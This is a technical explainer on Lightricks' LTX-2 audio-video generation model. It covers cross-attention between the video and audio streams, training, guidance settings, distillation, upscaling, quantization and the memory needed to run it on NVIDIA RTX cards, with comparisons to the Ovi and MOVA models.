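Each gate depends on the noise level of the other medium. This matters when a user supplies a finished recording and asks for a matching video. The recording is clean from the first step, whereas in ordinary generation the audio starts as pure noise. The video starts as pure noise in both cases, so a gate that depended only on the video's noise level would treat them alike. LTX-2's gate can let the clean recording through at full strength and hold back noisy audio.

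HaCohen and colleagues publish no gate values, so it is unknown whether the trained gates behave this way. They also describe the mechanism in two ways. In one passage, the scales and shifts depend on the other stream's hidden states (the contents of its tokens). In the detailed description and the published code, they depend on the noise levels instead.

Attention weights add up to 1, so even a video token for a blank wall must receive information from some part of the soundtrack. A gate that depends only on noise level scales that information equally for the wall and for an actor's mouth. The settings for LTX-2.3 turn on an additional gate for each attention head, computed from the receiving token, with values between 0 and 2. The model can therefore reduce the audio information that reaches the wall's token and increase what reaches the mouth's.

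A bug in Hugging Face's Diffusers library also provided some evidence that the noise-level signal affects the picture in LTX-2.3. The library had been passing 2,304 separate values, one per token, where Lightricks' code uses a single noise level for the other medium. diffusers' *[LTX-2.3] Fix cross-attn timestep, audio format, update parity-testing skill*, which records the fix, attributes a remaining difference of 3.56 between the pixels of the two versions to this bug.

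### The door slam, token by token

At 24 frames per second, and counting from 0, frame 48 appears exactly two seconds into the clip. It is the last of eight video frames in a latent frame that runs from 1.71 to 2.04 seconds and spans about eight audio tokens. The sound of the slam starts in the 51st audio token.

Suppose the prompt describes an actor saying "close the door", followed by the door slamming. Both streams receive this order of events from the prompt, but the door and the bang have not yet formed in the first denoising steps. The video stream's early estimates contain only coarse shapes and motion, perhaps a dark vertical patch that moves across the frame and stops near second 2. Audio tokens from around that time can pick up the sudden stop, which makes an impact sound more likely there than at second 3. Meanwhile, the length of the spoken line is taking shape in the audio stream.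 If the line runs until 1.9 seconds, the video tokens can use that timing to delay the slam until the actor has finished.

In later steps, the exchange can settle finer details. The 51st audio token can take information from the tokens for the door's edge, the wooden planks and the stone walls, which all affect how the slam sounds. The tokens for the door can also take information from the eight or so audio tokens in their latent frame. A sharp onset in the last of these means the door should still be moving in frames 41 to 47 and be shut in frame 48. Audio self-attention then connects the slam with the tokens that follow it, so the echo fades at a plausible rate.

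HaCohen and colleagues say the model learns to match events, such as a door shutting, to their sounds with "sub-frame precision", an error of less than one frame, or about 42 milliseconds at 24 frames per second. They report no measured time differences to support the claim. Position embeddings alone could not provide this precision, because each video token covers eight frames but has a single position in time. The token's contents must determine the exact frame in which the door shuts, and the decoder later turns those contents into eight frames.

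### What the attention maps show

HaCohen and colleagues published heat maps of the attention between the streams, laid over frames from generated clips. In one clip, the bright area follows a moving vehicle. In another, it shifts from one speaker to the other and then covers both when they talk at once. In a close-up of someone speaking, it centres on the lips.

The exchange between the streams uses no width or height, so the network must have located the vehicle and the lips in these maps from the contents of the tokens. *Ovi* (Low, Wang and Katyal, 2025) presents similar maps for its own model, in which speech highlights mouths, drumming highlights drums, and animal sounds highlight the relevant part of the animal. Ovi has two equal streams, so this ability does not depend on LTX-2's unequal design.

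The maps provide much less evidence about timing. A bright patch on the lips does not show that they close at the right moment for the "m" in "mind". Attention weights also measure only the share of information a token takes from each source, not how much that information changes the result, because the gate may shrink it afterwards. The LTX-2 maps are averages over all heads and layers, which hides any differences between them. The video-to-audio maps cover the first third of the steps, and the audio-to-video maps cover the last third. Finding out whether video has more influence early and audio has more influence late would require maps of both directions throughout.

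A direct test would be fairly easy. Lightricks' code has switches, used for guidance during generation, that skip the attention from audio to video or from video to audio. Researchers could generate the cellar clip from the same noise with a switch on and then off, and measure how far the sound of the slam shifts from the moment the door closes. The LTX-2 paper reports no such experiment.

### Why the streams are unequal

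HaCohen and colleagues gave the video stream more capacity because video contains much more information than sound. Both streams have 48 blocks, but the audio stream is half as wide, so each of its matrices has a quarter as many weights.

The released settings also help explain why the paper gives the sizes as 14 and 5 billion parameters in its abstract but 13 and 3 billion in its conclusion. An attention operation within a stream has four square matrices, each with width² weights. A standard feed-forward layer, which temporarily makes each token four times as wide, has as many weights as eight such matrices. Each stream has two attention operations and one feed-forward layer per block, for a total of 16 × width² weights.

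| Part | Calculation | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video stream | 48 × 16 × 4,096² | 12.9 billion |
| Audio stream | 48 × 16 × 2,048² | 3.2 billion |
| Attention between the streams | 48 × 2 × (2 × 4,096 × 2,048 + 2 × 2,048²) | 2.4 billion |

The total is 18.5 billion parameters, and smaller parts such as the AdaLN networks bring it close to 19 billion. The figures in the paper's conclusion fit the two streams without the connections between them. Adding half of the connections' parameters to each stream gives about 14.1 and 4.4 billion, close to the figures in the abstract. The abstract and conclusion therefore probably describe the same network but count its parameters differently.

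Making the audio stream narrower than the video stream mainly saves memory. An audio stream as wide as the video stream would add almost 10 billion weights, or about 19 gigabytes at 16 bits each. It would add only about one percent to the computation in the streams, because there are 112 video tokens for every audio token. On a consumer graphics card, an extra 19 gigabytes can be the difference between a model that fits in memory and one that doesn't.

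LTX-2.3 kept the same number of blocks and the same widths, although its parameter count rose to 22 billion. The larger text connectors probably account for part of the increase. Lightricks also labels the LTX-2.5 transformer "22b".

### How LTX-2 learned to match sound and picture

According to the conclusion of the LTX-2 paper, Lightricks started with a trained 13-billion-parameter video model and added the audio stream and the connections between the two streams. The paper does not name the video model, but LTXV-13B is the right size.

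Training applies flow matching to both kinds of latents, and the loss combines the errors in the two predicted velocities:

loss = w_v · (video velocity error)² + w_a · (audio velocity error)²

The weights w_v and w_a set the balance between video and audio, but the paper does not give their values. It also describes no separate loss for synchronization. The network can still learn to synchronize the streams, because information from one reduces the error in the other. Suppose noise hides most of a closing door, but the bang is still detectable at second 2. A network that uses the sound can put the door in the right place instead of spreading its estimate over many possible moments. This makes its error smaller, and training strengthens the connections that helped.

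The model can learn to synchronize sound and video only if the sound in its training clips relates to the picture. A clip of a door with pop music added in editing doesn't teach it how a door sounds. HaCohen and colleagues therefore used a subset of the LTX-Video training data, choosing clips with "significant and informative audio components". They do not give the number of clips or explain how they measured informativeness. They mention "progressive joint training" in the conclusion but do not describe its stages.

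The researchers also built a new captioning system that describes camera movement, lighting, what people do, music and background sounds. The captions include a word-for-word transcript of any dialogue and identify the speaker, language and accent. For the cellar clip, the caption "a man speaks" would not give the model his words, whereas a transcript connects "close the door" with particular sounds and lip movements.

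The training captions describe only what someone could see or hear, without interpreting emotions, so prompts written the same way may work better. For example, "He speaks quietly and looks at the floor" is closer to the captions than "he is full of regret".

### Ovi's equal streams and MOVA's bridge

Two other open models, Ovi and MOVA (SII-OpenMOSS team, *MOVA*, 2026), also use attention between a video network and an audio network, but they divide capacity between the two differently than LTX-2 does.

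| | LTX-2 | Ovi | MOVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video network | 13 billion | 5 billion | Two of 14 billion, one active at a time |
| Audio network | 3 billion | 5 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Connections | About 2.4 billion | About 1 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Shared time scale | Seconds | Audio positions scaled to video | Video positions scaled to audio |
| Noise levels in training | Not stated | Same for both media | Drawn separately |

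Ovi's two networks have the same 30 blocks and the same width, so their tokens can exchange information without matrices to convert between sizes. Low and colleagues argue that this match also preserves what each network learned before they were joined. Only the video network started with Wan 2.2's weights, although HaCohen and colleagues describe both networks as adapted from that model. Low and colleagues trained the audio network from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of sound, mostly speech, and added more sound effects in a second stage.

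They then connected the networks and trained only the attention layers, which contain 5.7 billion of the 11 billion parameters. The loss weights video at 0.85 and audio at 0.15. Picture quality was slightly lower than the original Wan model's, which they attribute to the narrower range of clips with sound.

Ovi has to correct for the different token rates of video and audio. A five-second clip has 31 time positions for video and 157 for audio, so a slam two seconds in falls near position 12 in the video network and 62 in the audio network. Ovi multiplies the audio positions by 31/157, or about 0.197, which changes 62 to about 12 and aligns the sound with the picture.

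Low and colleagues also tested ways to supply the prompt. An early version of the audio network, which had a separate text encoder for descriptions of sounds, could produce speech or sound effects but had trouble combining them. With one encoder for all the text, a standard score for how well the sound matched its description rose from 0.190 to 0.224, while the rate of wrong words hardly changed, going from 3.3 to 3.5 percent. LTX-2 falls between these two designs, with one language model for the whole prompt but a separate connector for each stream.

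Most of MOVA's new parameters are in the bridge between its video and audio networks, and the bridge has twice as many parameters as the audio network. In early experiments, the developers trained the bridge first, with the two networks frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole model. Results soon stopped improving, so they trained everything together from the start, using twice the learning rate for the bridge as for the networks. In the first phase, they also removed the prompt from half of the training examples so that the audio network had to rely on the picture and the video network had to rely on the sound.

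*MOVA* also argues against using the same noise level for both media, because a level that suits video may be too high or too low for sound. Drawing the levels separately also trains the model on clips in which one medium is nearly clean and the other is mostly noise, which is close to what happens when a user supplies a recording and asks for a video. LTX-2's gates accept a separate noise level for each medium, which suggests that Lightricks trained it on such combinations too, but the LTX-2 paper does not say so.

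Both teams also filtered their data for synchronization. Low and colleagues used SyncNet, a network that compares mouth movements with speech, and kept speech clips only if their estimated offset was at most three frames. They found that even a small amount of badly synchronized material harmed lip movements. MOVA's developers checked sound quality, picture quality and synchronization, and kept about 26 percent of their raw footage by duration. HaCohen and colleagues mention no synchronization filter for LTX-2. Because the training data differ so much, comparing the finished models cannot show whether unequal streams, equal streams or a large bridge works best.

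## From noise to a finished clip: guidance, fewer steps and upscaling

At every denoising step, the full LTX-2 model runs its transformer several times, and the software combines the results into one prediction. The extra runs provide guidance, which makes the clip follow the prompt more closely and ties the sound more tightly to the picture. They also take a large part of the generation time. Lightricks saves time with a distilled model that needs no guidance and with a procedure that drafts the clip at low resolution before adding detail.

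### How guidance works

A diffusion model tends to follow its prompt loosely, so it might give the cellar clip plain grey walls when the prompt asks for stone. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) counters this by having the model make one prediction with the prompt and another without it. The difference between the two predictions is the effect of the prompt. Adding a multiple of that difference exaggerates the effect, so the walls look more clearly like stone.

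LTX-2 treats the other medium in the same way. HaCohen and colleagues calculate the guided prediction for each stream as

M̂ = M(x,t,m) + s_t[M(x,t,m) − M(x,∅,m)] + s_m[M(x,t,m) − M(x,t,∅)]

Here M is the model's prediction, x is the noisy latent, t is the text prompt (not the noise level), m is the information from the other stream, and ∅ marks a missing input. The weights s_t and s_m control how strongly the formula exaggerates the effects of the text and the other stream. For their published results, the researchers set both weights to 3 in the video stream, and set s_t to 7 and s_m to 3 in the audio stream.

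Take a single number in the video latents. Suppose the model predicts 1.0 with both inputs, 0.8 without the prompt and 0.9 without the sound. The guided prediction is then

1.0 + 3 × (1.0 − 0.8) + 3 × (1.0 − 0.9) = 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.9

With the audio settings, the same three predictions would give 1.0 + 1.4 + 0.3 = 2.7. The paper does not explain why audio needs a higher text weight. One likely reason is that a spoken line such as "close the door" has to match the prompt word for word, while many different-looking walls would fit a prompt for a stone wall.

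The formula uses three predictions, so each step runs the transformer three times. Each run produces a prediction for both video and audio, so the two streams don't need separate runs.

Lightricks' own settings add a fourth evaluation for spatio-temporal guidance (STG). STG disturbs one of the 48 transformer blocks to get a deliberately worse prediction, then pushes the result away from it. *LTX-2 Pipelines*, the company's guide to its ready-made Python pipelines, recommends STG, and Lightricks' *End-of-January LTX-2 Drop* (2026) suggests raising the STG setting when rigid objects break apart, as the cellar door might while it swings. The software also usually replaces the missing prompt with a negative prompt, a list of faults such as "shaky" and "deformed", so that guidance steers away from them.

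Strong guidance can make values too large, which can cause garish colours and distorted sound. In the example, the result of 1.9 is higher than any of the three predictions used to calculate it. The pipelines therefore scale the result 70 percent of the way back in the recommended settings. If guidance had enlarged every number in the clip by the same factor, this would reduce 1.9 to 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.9 = 1.27.

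### Why "CFG=1" means no guidance

Setting s_t and s_m to zero in the paper's formula turns guidance off, because only the first term remains. In the software, the "off" value is 1. Most programs start from the prediction without the prompt and write CFG as

prediction without prompt + g × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At g = 1, the two predictions without the prompt cancel out, leaving the ordinary prediction with the prompt. A text weight of s_t in the paper therefore corresponds to g = s_t + 1 in the software, so the paper's weight of 3 should correspond to g = 4.

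An early example on Lightricks' model page set the guidance scale to 4, which matches the formula. But the pipelines guide recommends the same values as the paper, 3 for video text, 7 for audio text and 3 for the other medium, and lists 1 as the value that turns each of them off. With those settings, the video example comes to 1.0 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.6 instead of 1.9. Since the values match, the researchers probably copied them from their software and wrote the formula in the other convention. Anyone who reimplements LTX-2 from the paper alone may therefore get stronger guidance than Lightricks used.

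### What stronger synchronization costs

HaCohen and colleagues write that a higher s_m makes sound and picture match better in timing and content, but they publish no measurements. *MOVA* reports measurements for a similar rule on a different model. That rule starts from a prediction made without the text or the other medium, adds the effect of the other medium multiplied by s_B, and then adds the effect of the text. It also takes three evaluations per step, and an s_B of 1 means no extra guidance from the other medium.

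They tested five values on the version of MOVA that generates video at 360p:

| s_B | Timing error (lower is better) | Lip-sync confidence (higher is better) | Speech quality (higher is better) | Speaker and word errors (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.475 | 6.278 | 3.797 | 0.177 |
| 2.0 | 0.421 | 7.331 | 3.748 | 0.185 |
| 3.0 | 0.388 | 7.774 | 3.686 | 0.188 |
| 3.5 | 0.351 | 7.800 | 3.674 | 0.247 |
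| 4.0 | 0.365 | 7.891 | 3.631 | 0.264 |

The last column shows the share of characters that a transcription program gets wrong in clips with several speakers, where each line must also come from the right person.

Stronger guidance improved synchronization but made speech worse. More than 90 percent of the total gain in lip-sync confidence came by guidance of 3.0. Speaker errors had hardly changed by then, but they jumped between 3.0 and 3.5. The MOVA paper states that the timing error was lowest at 4.0, but the lowest value in its own table is at 3.5.

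The loss of speech quality is the less certain finding. In the 720p version of MOVA, raising s_B from 1.0 to 3.5 slightly improved the speech score, from 3.671 to 3.751, but speaker errors still rose from 0.149 to 0.218. The developers attribute the increase in errors to the prompt losing relative weight, so the model follows instructions about who says what less closely.

Viewers did not prefer the better-synchronized clips either. In a test where people chose between pairs of clips, the 720p model's rating fell from 1025.3 to 1014.5 with the stronger guidance. On the developers' rating scale, that gap means viewers would choose the version without the stronger guidance only about 52 times out of 100.

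The same trade-off may exist in LTX-2, which already has trouble assigning lines when several people speak. If the wrong person speaks a line, a user could try lowering the cross-medium setting before rewriting the prompt. Nobody has published the equivalent table for LTX-2, and the two models differ too much to assume that errors would jump at the same value.

Lightricks gives conflicting advice on how strong to make cross-medium guidance. *LTX-2 ComfyUI Nodes*, the documentation for its ComfyUI add-ons, says users can control video and audio independently "without trade-offs", but later describes a choice between tight synchronization, which suits dialogue, and more natural movement. It also warns that high values can ruin a clip and suggests a baseline of 1, which turns the guidance off, whereas the pipelines guide recommends 3. For dialogue, 3 seems the better starting point. As a compromise,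 a ComfyUI node can apply the guidance during only a chosen part of the denoising, which also avoids the extra evaluations in the other steps.

### Eight steps instead of 40

The distilled model takes 8 steps and runs at CFG=1, which requires one evaluation per step, or 8 in total. The full model takes 40 steps in Lightricks' pipelines. The paper's formula requires three evaluations per step, for a total of 120, which is 15 times as many as the distilled model. Spatio-temporal guidance adds a fourth evaluation per step, which raises the total to 160, or 20 times as many.

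The steps of the distilled model are very uneven. A copy of the Diffusers code on Hugging Face lists the noise levels:

1.0 → 0.994 → 0.988 → 0.981 → 0.975 → 0.909 → 0.725 → 0.422 → 0

The first four steps together remove only 2.5 percent of the noise, and the last one removes 42 percent. The early steps are probably so small because they determine where the actor stands and when the door moves, and small steps let the model correct either one. The rest is mostly detail, which the model can predict in large steps.

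In its instructions for the distilled LTX-2.5, Lightricks warns that if users request a number of steps instead of supplying the schedule's list of noise levels, the software spaces the steps evenly, which lowers the quality without any error message.

The LTX-2 paper does not describe how Lightricks trained the distilled model. In general, developers train such a model to reproduce in one step what the original does in several. The training often builds in the effect of guidance, which would explain why this model works without applying it separately. Users have less control over the distilled model, because negative prompts have no effect at CFG=1 and the settings for prompt and synchronization are not available. GamesBeat's article on the release reported "minimal quality trade-offs", but Lightricks published no scores comparing the two versions.

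Users of the full model can save time in other ways. Lightricks offers a different way to calculate each step, called gradient estimation, which cuts the number of steps from 40 to between 20 and 30. The company says this maintains quality. At three evaluations per step, generation still takes 60 to 90 evaluations. The ComfyUI add-ons can also skip steps for just the audio or just the video. Lightricks claims that generation is twice as fast if the audio stream skips every other step while the video stream runs at every step. That is hard to believe, because the audio stream accounts for very little of the computation.

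### From a half-megapixel draft to 1080p

LTX-2 generates high-resolution clips in stages because the computation needed for attention grows quickly with the number of tokens. At 1920 × 1088 pixels, the closest valid size to 1080p, the 121-frame cellar clip has 60 × 34 × 16 = 32,640 video tokens. At half the width and height, it has 8,160 tokens, and the model has a sixteenth as many pairs of tokens to compare.

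HaCohen and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. **Draft.** The model generates the clip at about 0.5 megapixels, for example 960 × 544. This settles the composition, the movement and the synchronization with the sound.
2. **Upscaling.** A separate network, the latent upscaler, doubles the width and height of the video latents. It works on the latents directly, so there is no need to decode the draft into pixels and encode it again.
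3. **Refinement.** The software divides the enlarged latents into overlapping tiles, in space and in time. The main model refines each tile separately and adds details such as skin texture.
4. **Blending and decoding.** The software blends the tiles while they are still latents, and the VAE decoder turns the result into frames.

Refinement adds noise to the enlarged draft and then removes it. In the published code, this stage starts at a noise level of 0.909, so by the mixing formula the model receives 9 percent enlarged draft and 91 percent fresh noise. The model can still detect the shape of the door because it extends over many neighbouring latents, while the noise differs randomly from one to the next. The grain of the door's planks is lost, so the model generates new grain at the higher resolution.

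The second stage uses no guidance and takes only three steps, because the code lists three noise levels before zero. The pipelines guide gives the number as four, perhaps because it includes the zero. Users of the full model load the distilled LoRA for this stage, so both versions of LTX-2 finish a clip in much the same way.

The second stage reduces the distilled model's advantage because it takes the same time with both models. An evaluation in this stage handles four times as many tokens as one in the first, so it takes 4 to 16 times as long, depending on how much of the time goes into attention. If a first-stage evaluation counts as one unit, the full model takes 120 units for the draft and 12 to 48 for refinement, while the distilled model takes 8 units and the same 12 to 48. The two stages together are therefore about three to seven times faster with the distilled model, compared with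 15 times for the first stage alone. The time for encoding the prompt and decoding the frames reduces the difference further.

The sound goes through the second stage too. According to Hugging Face's Diffusers documentation, the software adds noise to both the audio and video latents, then denoises them. The actor's voice in the finished clip can therefore differ slightly from the draft. The pipeline for generating video from a recording instead holds the audio fixed in both stages and puts the original file in the finished clip, so the recording keeps the high frequencies that LTX-2's audio encoder would remove.

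#### What the tiles do

Tiles mainly save memory. If the software cut the 1920 × 1088 clip into four quarters, the model would handle only about 8,160 tokens at a time, plus the overlap. The overlap prevents visible seams because the software can shift gradually from one tile's version to the other's. If a latent value is 0.6 in the left tile and 0.8 in the right, a simple blend gives 0.65 a quarter of the way across the overlap and 0.7 in the middle.

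The drawback is that the model refines each tile without information from the others. It might give the cellar wall a rough surface in one tile and a smoother one in the next, although the shared draft limits how much the tiles can differ. The paper gives no tile size and does not compare clips refined with and without tiles.

Most home users will not encounter this kind of tiling in the refinement stage. Lightricks' descriptions of its ready-made pipelines include the upscaler and the second round of denoising, but no tiles. The Diffusers documentation uses tiles only for decoding, and says most users need them there to avoid running out of memory. At this size, the decoder produces about 758 million colour values for a five-second clip.

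### What "native 4K at 50 frames per second" means

GamesBeat reported at the release that LTX-2 could generate clips of up to 20 seconds "at native 4K resolution and 50 frames per second". Lightricks also says on a product page that 4K requires no upscaling. The technical paper, however, describes output at 1080p, which has a quarter as many pixels as 4K, and the model uses the latent upscaler to reach even that resolution.

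The three figures are separate maximums. A clip with all of them at once would have 1,001 frames and, at 3840 × 2176 pixels, about 1.03 million video tokens. That is 73 times as many as the cellar clip has at 1280 × 704, with more than 5,000 times as many pairs to compare. Lightricks did not offer this combination even on its own servers, as Lightricks' *Supported Models* makes clear:

| Paid version of LTX-2 | Resolution | Longest clip at 25 frames per second | Longest clip at 50 frames per second |
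| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 1080p | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Fast | 1440p and 4K | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Pro | 1080p, 1440p and 4K | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

Customers could generate up to 10 seconds of 4K video at 50 frames per second, or up to 20 seconds of 1080p video at 25 frames per second. For the fast version at 1080p, both limits come to about 500 frames, so the constraint was probably the number of frames.

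In the paid service, Lightricks' *LTX-2.3* still limits 4K clips to 10 seconds and allows 20 seconds only at 720p and 1080p. Lightricks' *API Changelog* lists the removal of LTX-2 from the service under 16 August 2026. The more expensive version of LTX-2.5 started at 1080p and gained 4K and 48 frames per second on 2 September. In November, Lightricks added a separate service that upscales existing videos to as much as 8K.

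The word "native" is harder to defend than the number of pixels, because the published procedure begins with a half-megapixel draft and doubles it, which involves upscaling. Lightricks could fairly argue that this differs from ordinary upscaling, since the main model generates new detail at the final size instead of sharpening finished frames. The paid service may have worked differently, as the table gives only the size of the finished video.

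For people who run the model themselves, Lightricks publishes rules for valid dimensions and frame counts rather than a list of supported resolutions. The single-stage pipeline typically produces video at 768 × 512 pixels, and the two-stage example in the Diffusers documentation doubles both dimensions to 1536 × 1024. An example for running Lightricks' newer LTX-2.5 with the program vLLM-Omni goes up to 1920 × 1088.

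The rules do permit 4K, since a user could generate a draft at 1920 × 1088 and double it to 3840 × 2176. But that draft would have four times as many pixels as the one in the paper, and the refinement stage would have to process 130,560 tokens for five seconds of video. NVIDIA's workflow for home graphics cards avoids this by generating a smaller clip and upscaling the finished frames to 4K.

Users can reach 50 frames per second at home by requesting that rate directly, which doubles the number of frames for the same length, or by using the temporal upscaler that Lightricks released with the model. Using the upscaler takes less computation because the main model has to draft only half the frames. But when LTX-2.3 was the current version, the Lightricks code repository still described the upscaler as a part for future pipelines, so Python users had to build that step themselves.

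## Running LTX-2 on NVIDIA RTX graphics cards

The main obstacle to running LTX-2 at home is memory. Consumer graphics cards typically have between 8 and 32 GB of VRAM, but the transformer's 19 billion weights alone take 38 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Users get around this by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization) and keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory.

### What takes up the memory

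The text encoder, Gemma 3, adds another 12 billion weights. Multiplying the number of weights by the size of each gives these totals:

| Part | BF16 (16 bits) | FP8 (8 bits) | NVFP4 (about 4.5 bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 19 billion weights | 38 GB | 19 GB | 10.7 GB |
| Text encoder, 12 billion weights | 24 GB | 12 GB | 6.8 GB |

The card also needs memory for the decoders and for activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for every token. Unlike the weights, activations take more memory as a clip's length or resolution increases. For the cellar clip at 1280 × 704 pixels, one copy of the video tokens takes about 115 MB at 16 bits, and the feed-forward layer temporarily expands it to four times that size. At 1920 × 1088 pixels, that layer needs about 1.1 GB, and the card has to hold other intermediate results too.

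Lightricks' own files are larger than the table suggests. codeshrew (2026), a blogger who tested the distilled model on an RTX 3090, lists it at 40.3 GB in BF16 and 27.1 GB in FP8. Both files also contain the VAEs. Converting a weight from BF16 to FP8 saves one byte, so the 13.2 GB difference means Lightricks converted about 13 billion weights and left about 7 billion at 16 bits. The NVFP4 transformer is also larger than 10.7 GB, at 14.5 GB in the copy that DeepBeepMeep posted in *Upload ltx-2-19b-dev-fp4_diffusion_model.safetensors*.

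Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running AI models, converts more of the model in its *LTX-2-FP8* version, where the transformer takes 18.9 GB. With the text encoder and other parts loaded, the total is about 37 GB, compared with 55 GB when the transformer stays in BF16. Even 37 GB is more than the 32 GB on an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's largest consumer card.

The text encoder, transformer and decoders run one after another, so software can clear each part from the card's memory before loading the next. Whether the model fits on a card therefore depends more on the size of the largest part than on the total.

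### How FP8 and NVFP4 store a weight

FP8 stores a number in eight bits. In the variant LTX-2 uses, one bit holds the sign, four hold the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and three hold the fraction. Three fraction bits allow eight evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 0.5 and 1, the values are 0.0625 apart, so FP8 rounds a weight of 0.6 to 0.625. BF16 has 128 values in the same interval and rounds 0.6 to about 0.602.

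NVFP4 has four bits per weight, which are enough for only eight sizes, each positive or negative: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover a useful range, the format divides the weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block a scale, s. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* gives the formula for recovering a weight x from its four-bit value x_q:

x = x_q × s

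If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the format can use a scale of 0.02 and store that weight as 6. A weight of 0.055 in the same block becomes 2.75, which rounds to 3, and the card reads it back as 0.06. If a single scale had to cover a whole matrix whose largest weight is 1.2, the scale would be 0.2, and the weight of 0.055 would come back as 0.1, almost twice its real value. Using a separate scale for each small block limits the loss of precision from a large weight to that block, instead of spreading it across thousands of smaller weights.

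Each block's scale is an FP8 number, so it adds 8/16 = 0.5 bits per weight, for a total of 4.5. Each matrix also has one 32-bit scale, which adds almost nothing.

#### Which parts stay at higher precision

Most of the weights are in the large attention and feed-forward matrices, and developers convert these to lower precision. The rest of the network is small but easily damaged by conversion. The Hugging Face user guillaume127 warns in *LTX 2.5 (22B Distilled Transformer)* that converting everything to FP8 causes black frames or visual noise. guillaume127's version keeps the normalization layers, the AdaLN scales, shifts and gates, and the layers where video and audio enter the network in BF16. An error in a gate changes everything that passes through it, and converting a gate would save very little memory because it has so few weights.

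*LTX-2.5 NVFP4 + ConvRot INT8 quant for ComfyUI*, another user's version, keeps the first two and last two of the 48 blocks in BF16, which Lightricks does not, and uses eight bits instead of four for attention.

Quantization changes LTX-2's output but doesn't always make it look worse. Unsloth generated the same clips from the same starting noise in BF16 and FP8, then compared the first frames using LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and gives identical images a score of 0. The average score was 0.26. Small rounding errors add up over the denoising steps, so the stones in a cellar might be in different places but look just as good. Codeshrew compared FP8 and BF16 clips side by side at 1080p and could not consistently tell which was which.

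The loss in quality is easier to see at four bits. In *LTX-2.3-quants*, the Hugging Face user Hippotes found that smaller formats looked a bit "fuzzy" around the edges, although motion, sound and lighting held up well. LTX's *Quantization Formats For Faster Local AI Video Inference* warns that smooth motion and fine texture may suffer. For LTX-2.3, Lightricks tried to limit these faults with quantization-aware distillation, which applies the rounding during training so that the model can learn to compensate.

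### Which cards can calculate in these formats

Storing weights in a small format saves memory on any card that can convert them back, but it saves computing time only if the card can multiply numbers in that format directly.

- **RTX 30 series (Ampere).** These cards have no FP8 arithmetic. They can store FP8 weights, but the software converts them to a larger format before each calculation.
- **RTX 40 series (Ada Lovelace).** These cards calculate in FP8. They can load NVFP4 files only through what DDB, in *LTX-2.5 ComfyUI Quants by DDB*, calls a fallback, which saves memory without the special four-bit hardware.
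- **RTX 50 series (Blackwell).** These cards calculate in both FP8 and NVFP4.

Running NVFP4 models at full speed requires the right software as well as the right card. In January 2026, ComfyUI needed a build of PyTorch (the software library it runs on) made for version 13 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. With an older build, NVFP4 models still ran but could take up to twice as long as FP8 models. A user who switches to the smaller NVFP4 file and finds it slower should check the PyTorch build first.

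To run at full four-bit speed, the card must also round the activations to four bits, because it multiplies them by the weights. This is riskier than rounding the weights alone. *LTX 2.5 Diffusers NVFP4*, a version of the newer model, leaves the activations at higher precision because rounding them produced grainy, distorted video in its developer's tests. Hippotes got only slightly fuzzy edges from NVFP4, so the damage probably depends on how carefully the developer converts the model.

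### Weight streaming

When a model does not fit in VRAM, ComfyUI keeps some of the weights in system memory and copies them to the card as each layer needs them. NVIDIA calls this weight streaming. The card still does the same calculations, so streaming does not reduce quality, but the weights kept in system memory must be copied to the card again each time the transformer runs.

That connection, PCIe, is much slower than the card's own memory. A full-width PCIe 4.0 slot carries at most about 32 GB per second, so transferring 10 GB of missing weights takes at least a third of a second per evaluation. This would add only about 3 seconds to the distilled model's first stage, which uses 8 evaluations, but almost a minute to the full model, which can use 160.

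ComfyUI reduces the delay by copying the next weights while the card calculates with the current ones. It also uses pinned memory, a reserved area that the card can read without an extra copy. ComfyUI turned both features on by default in December 2025. Together they make generation 10 to 50 percent faster for models that do not fit in the card's memory. The gain was smaller in a slot with half the PCIe lanes.

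Streaming can still slow generation considerably. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide For LTX-2 In ComfyUI* reports that an RTX 5090 generates a four-second clip at 720p in about 25 seconds, but needs three minutes for an eight-second clip because it doesn't fit in 32 GB. Two four-second clips would take about 50 seconds. Doubling a clip's length roughly doubles the number of tokens and at most quadruples the computation, which would take 100 seconds, so at least 80 of the 180 seconds probably come from streaming.

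Generation is sometimes slow because a component stays in VRAM after it is no longer needed. When guillaume127 ran LTX-2.5 on an RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of VRAM, the text encoder still took up 14.6 GB after it had processed the prompt. The transformer therefore had to stream its weights, so each step took 16 seconds and a clip took more than 10 minutes. Clearing the text encoder from VRAM before the transformer ran cut the total to about 99 seconds.

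ComfyUI later replaced its memory system with Dynamic VRAM. The old system estimated in advance how much memory a model would need, and a wrong estimate could crash the program. ComfyUI now waits until a layer needs a weight and then checks for space. If there is room, the weight stays on the card for the next step. If not, the program makes a temporary copy and discards it after the layer has run. It also stops looking for permanent space for weights that did not fit, since repeated attempts would waste time.

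The new system also needs less RAM, because it can reread weights from the model file instead of keeping its own copy. ComfyUI tested it with Wan2.2, whose two networks take 56 GB at 16-bit precision, on an RTX 5060 in computers with 32 and 64 GB of RAM. At launch, the new system worked only with NVIDIA cards on Windows and Linux.

### Which clips fit on which card

The official requirements for LTX-2 are hard to reconcile with what people run. Since LTX-2.3, LTX has listed a minimum of 32 GB of VRAM, which among consumer cards only the RTX 5090 has. But for the same version, Lightricks advises that 16 GB is enough for previews and 24 to 32 GB is best for one person's production work. NVIDIA's launch guide covers cards with as little as 8 GB. The 32 GB minimum probably assumes the unquantized model.

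| VRAM | Example | Recommended or measured clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 GB | RTX 3060 | 3 seconds at 540p (NVIDIA) |
| 16 GB | RTX 5070 Ti | 4 seconds at 540p or 720p (NVIDIA) |
| 24 GB | RTX 3090 | 4 seconds at 720p (NVIDIA); 5 seconds at 1080p in 198 seconds (codeshrew) |
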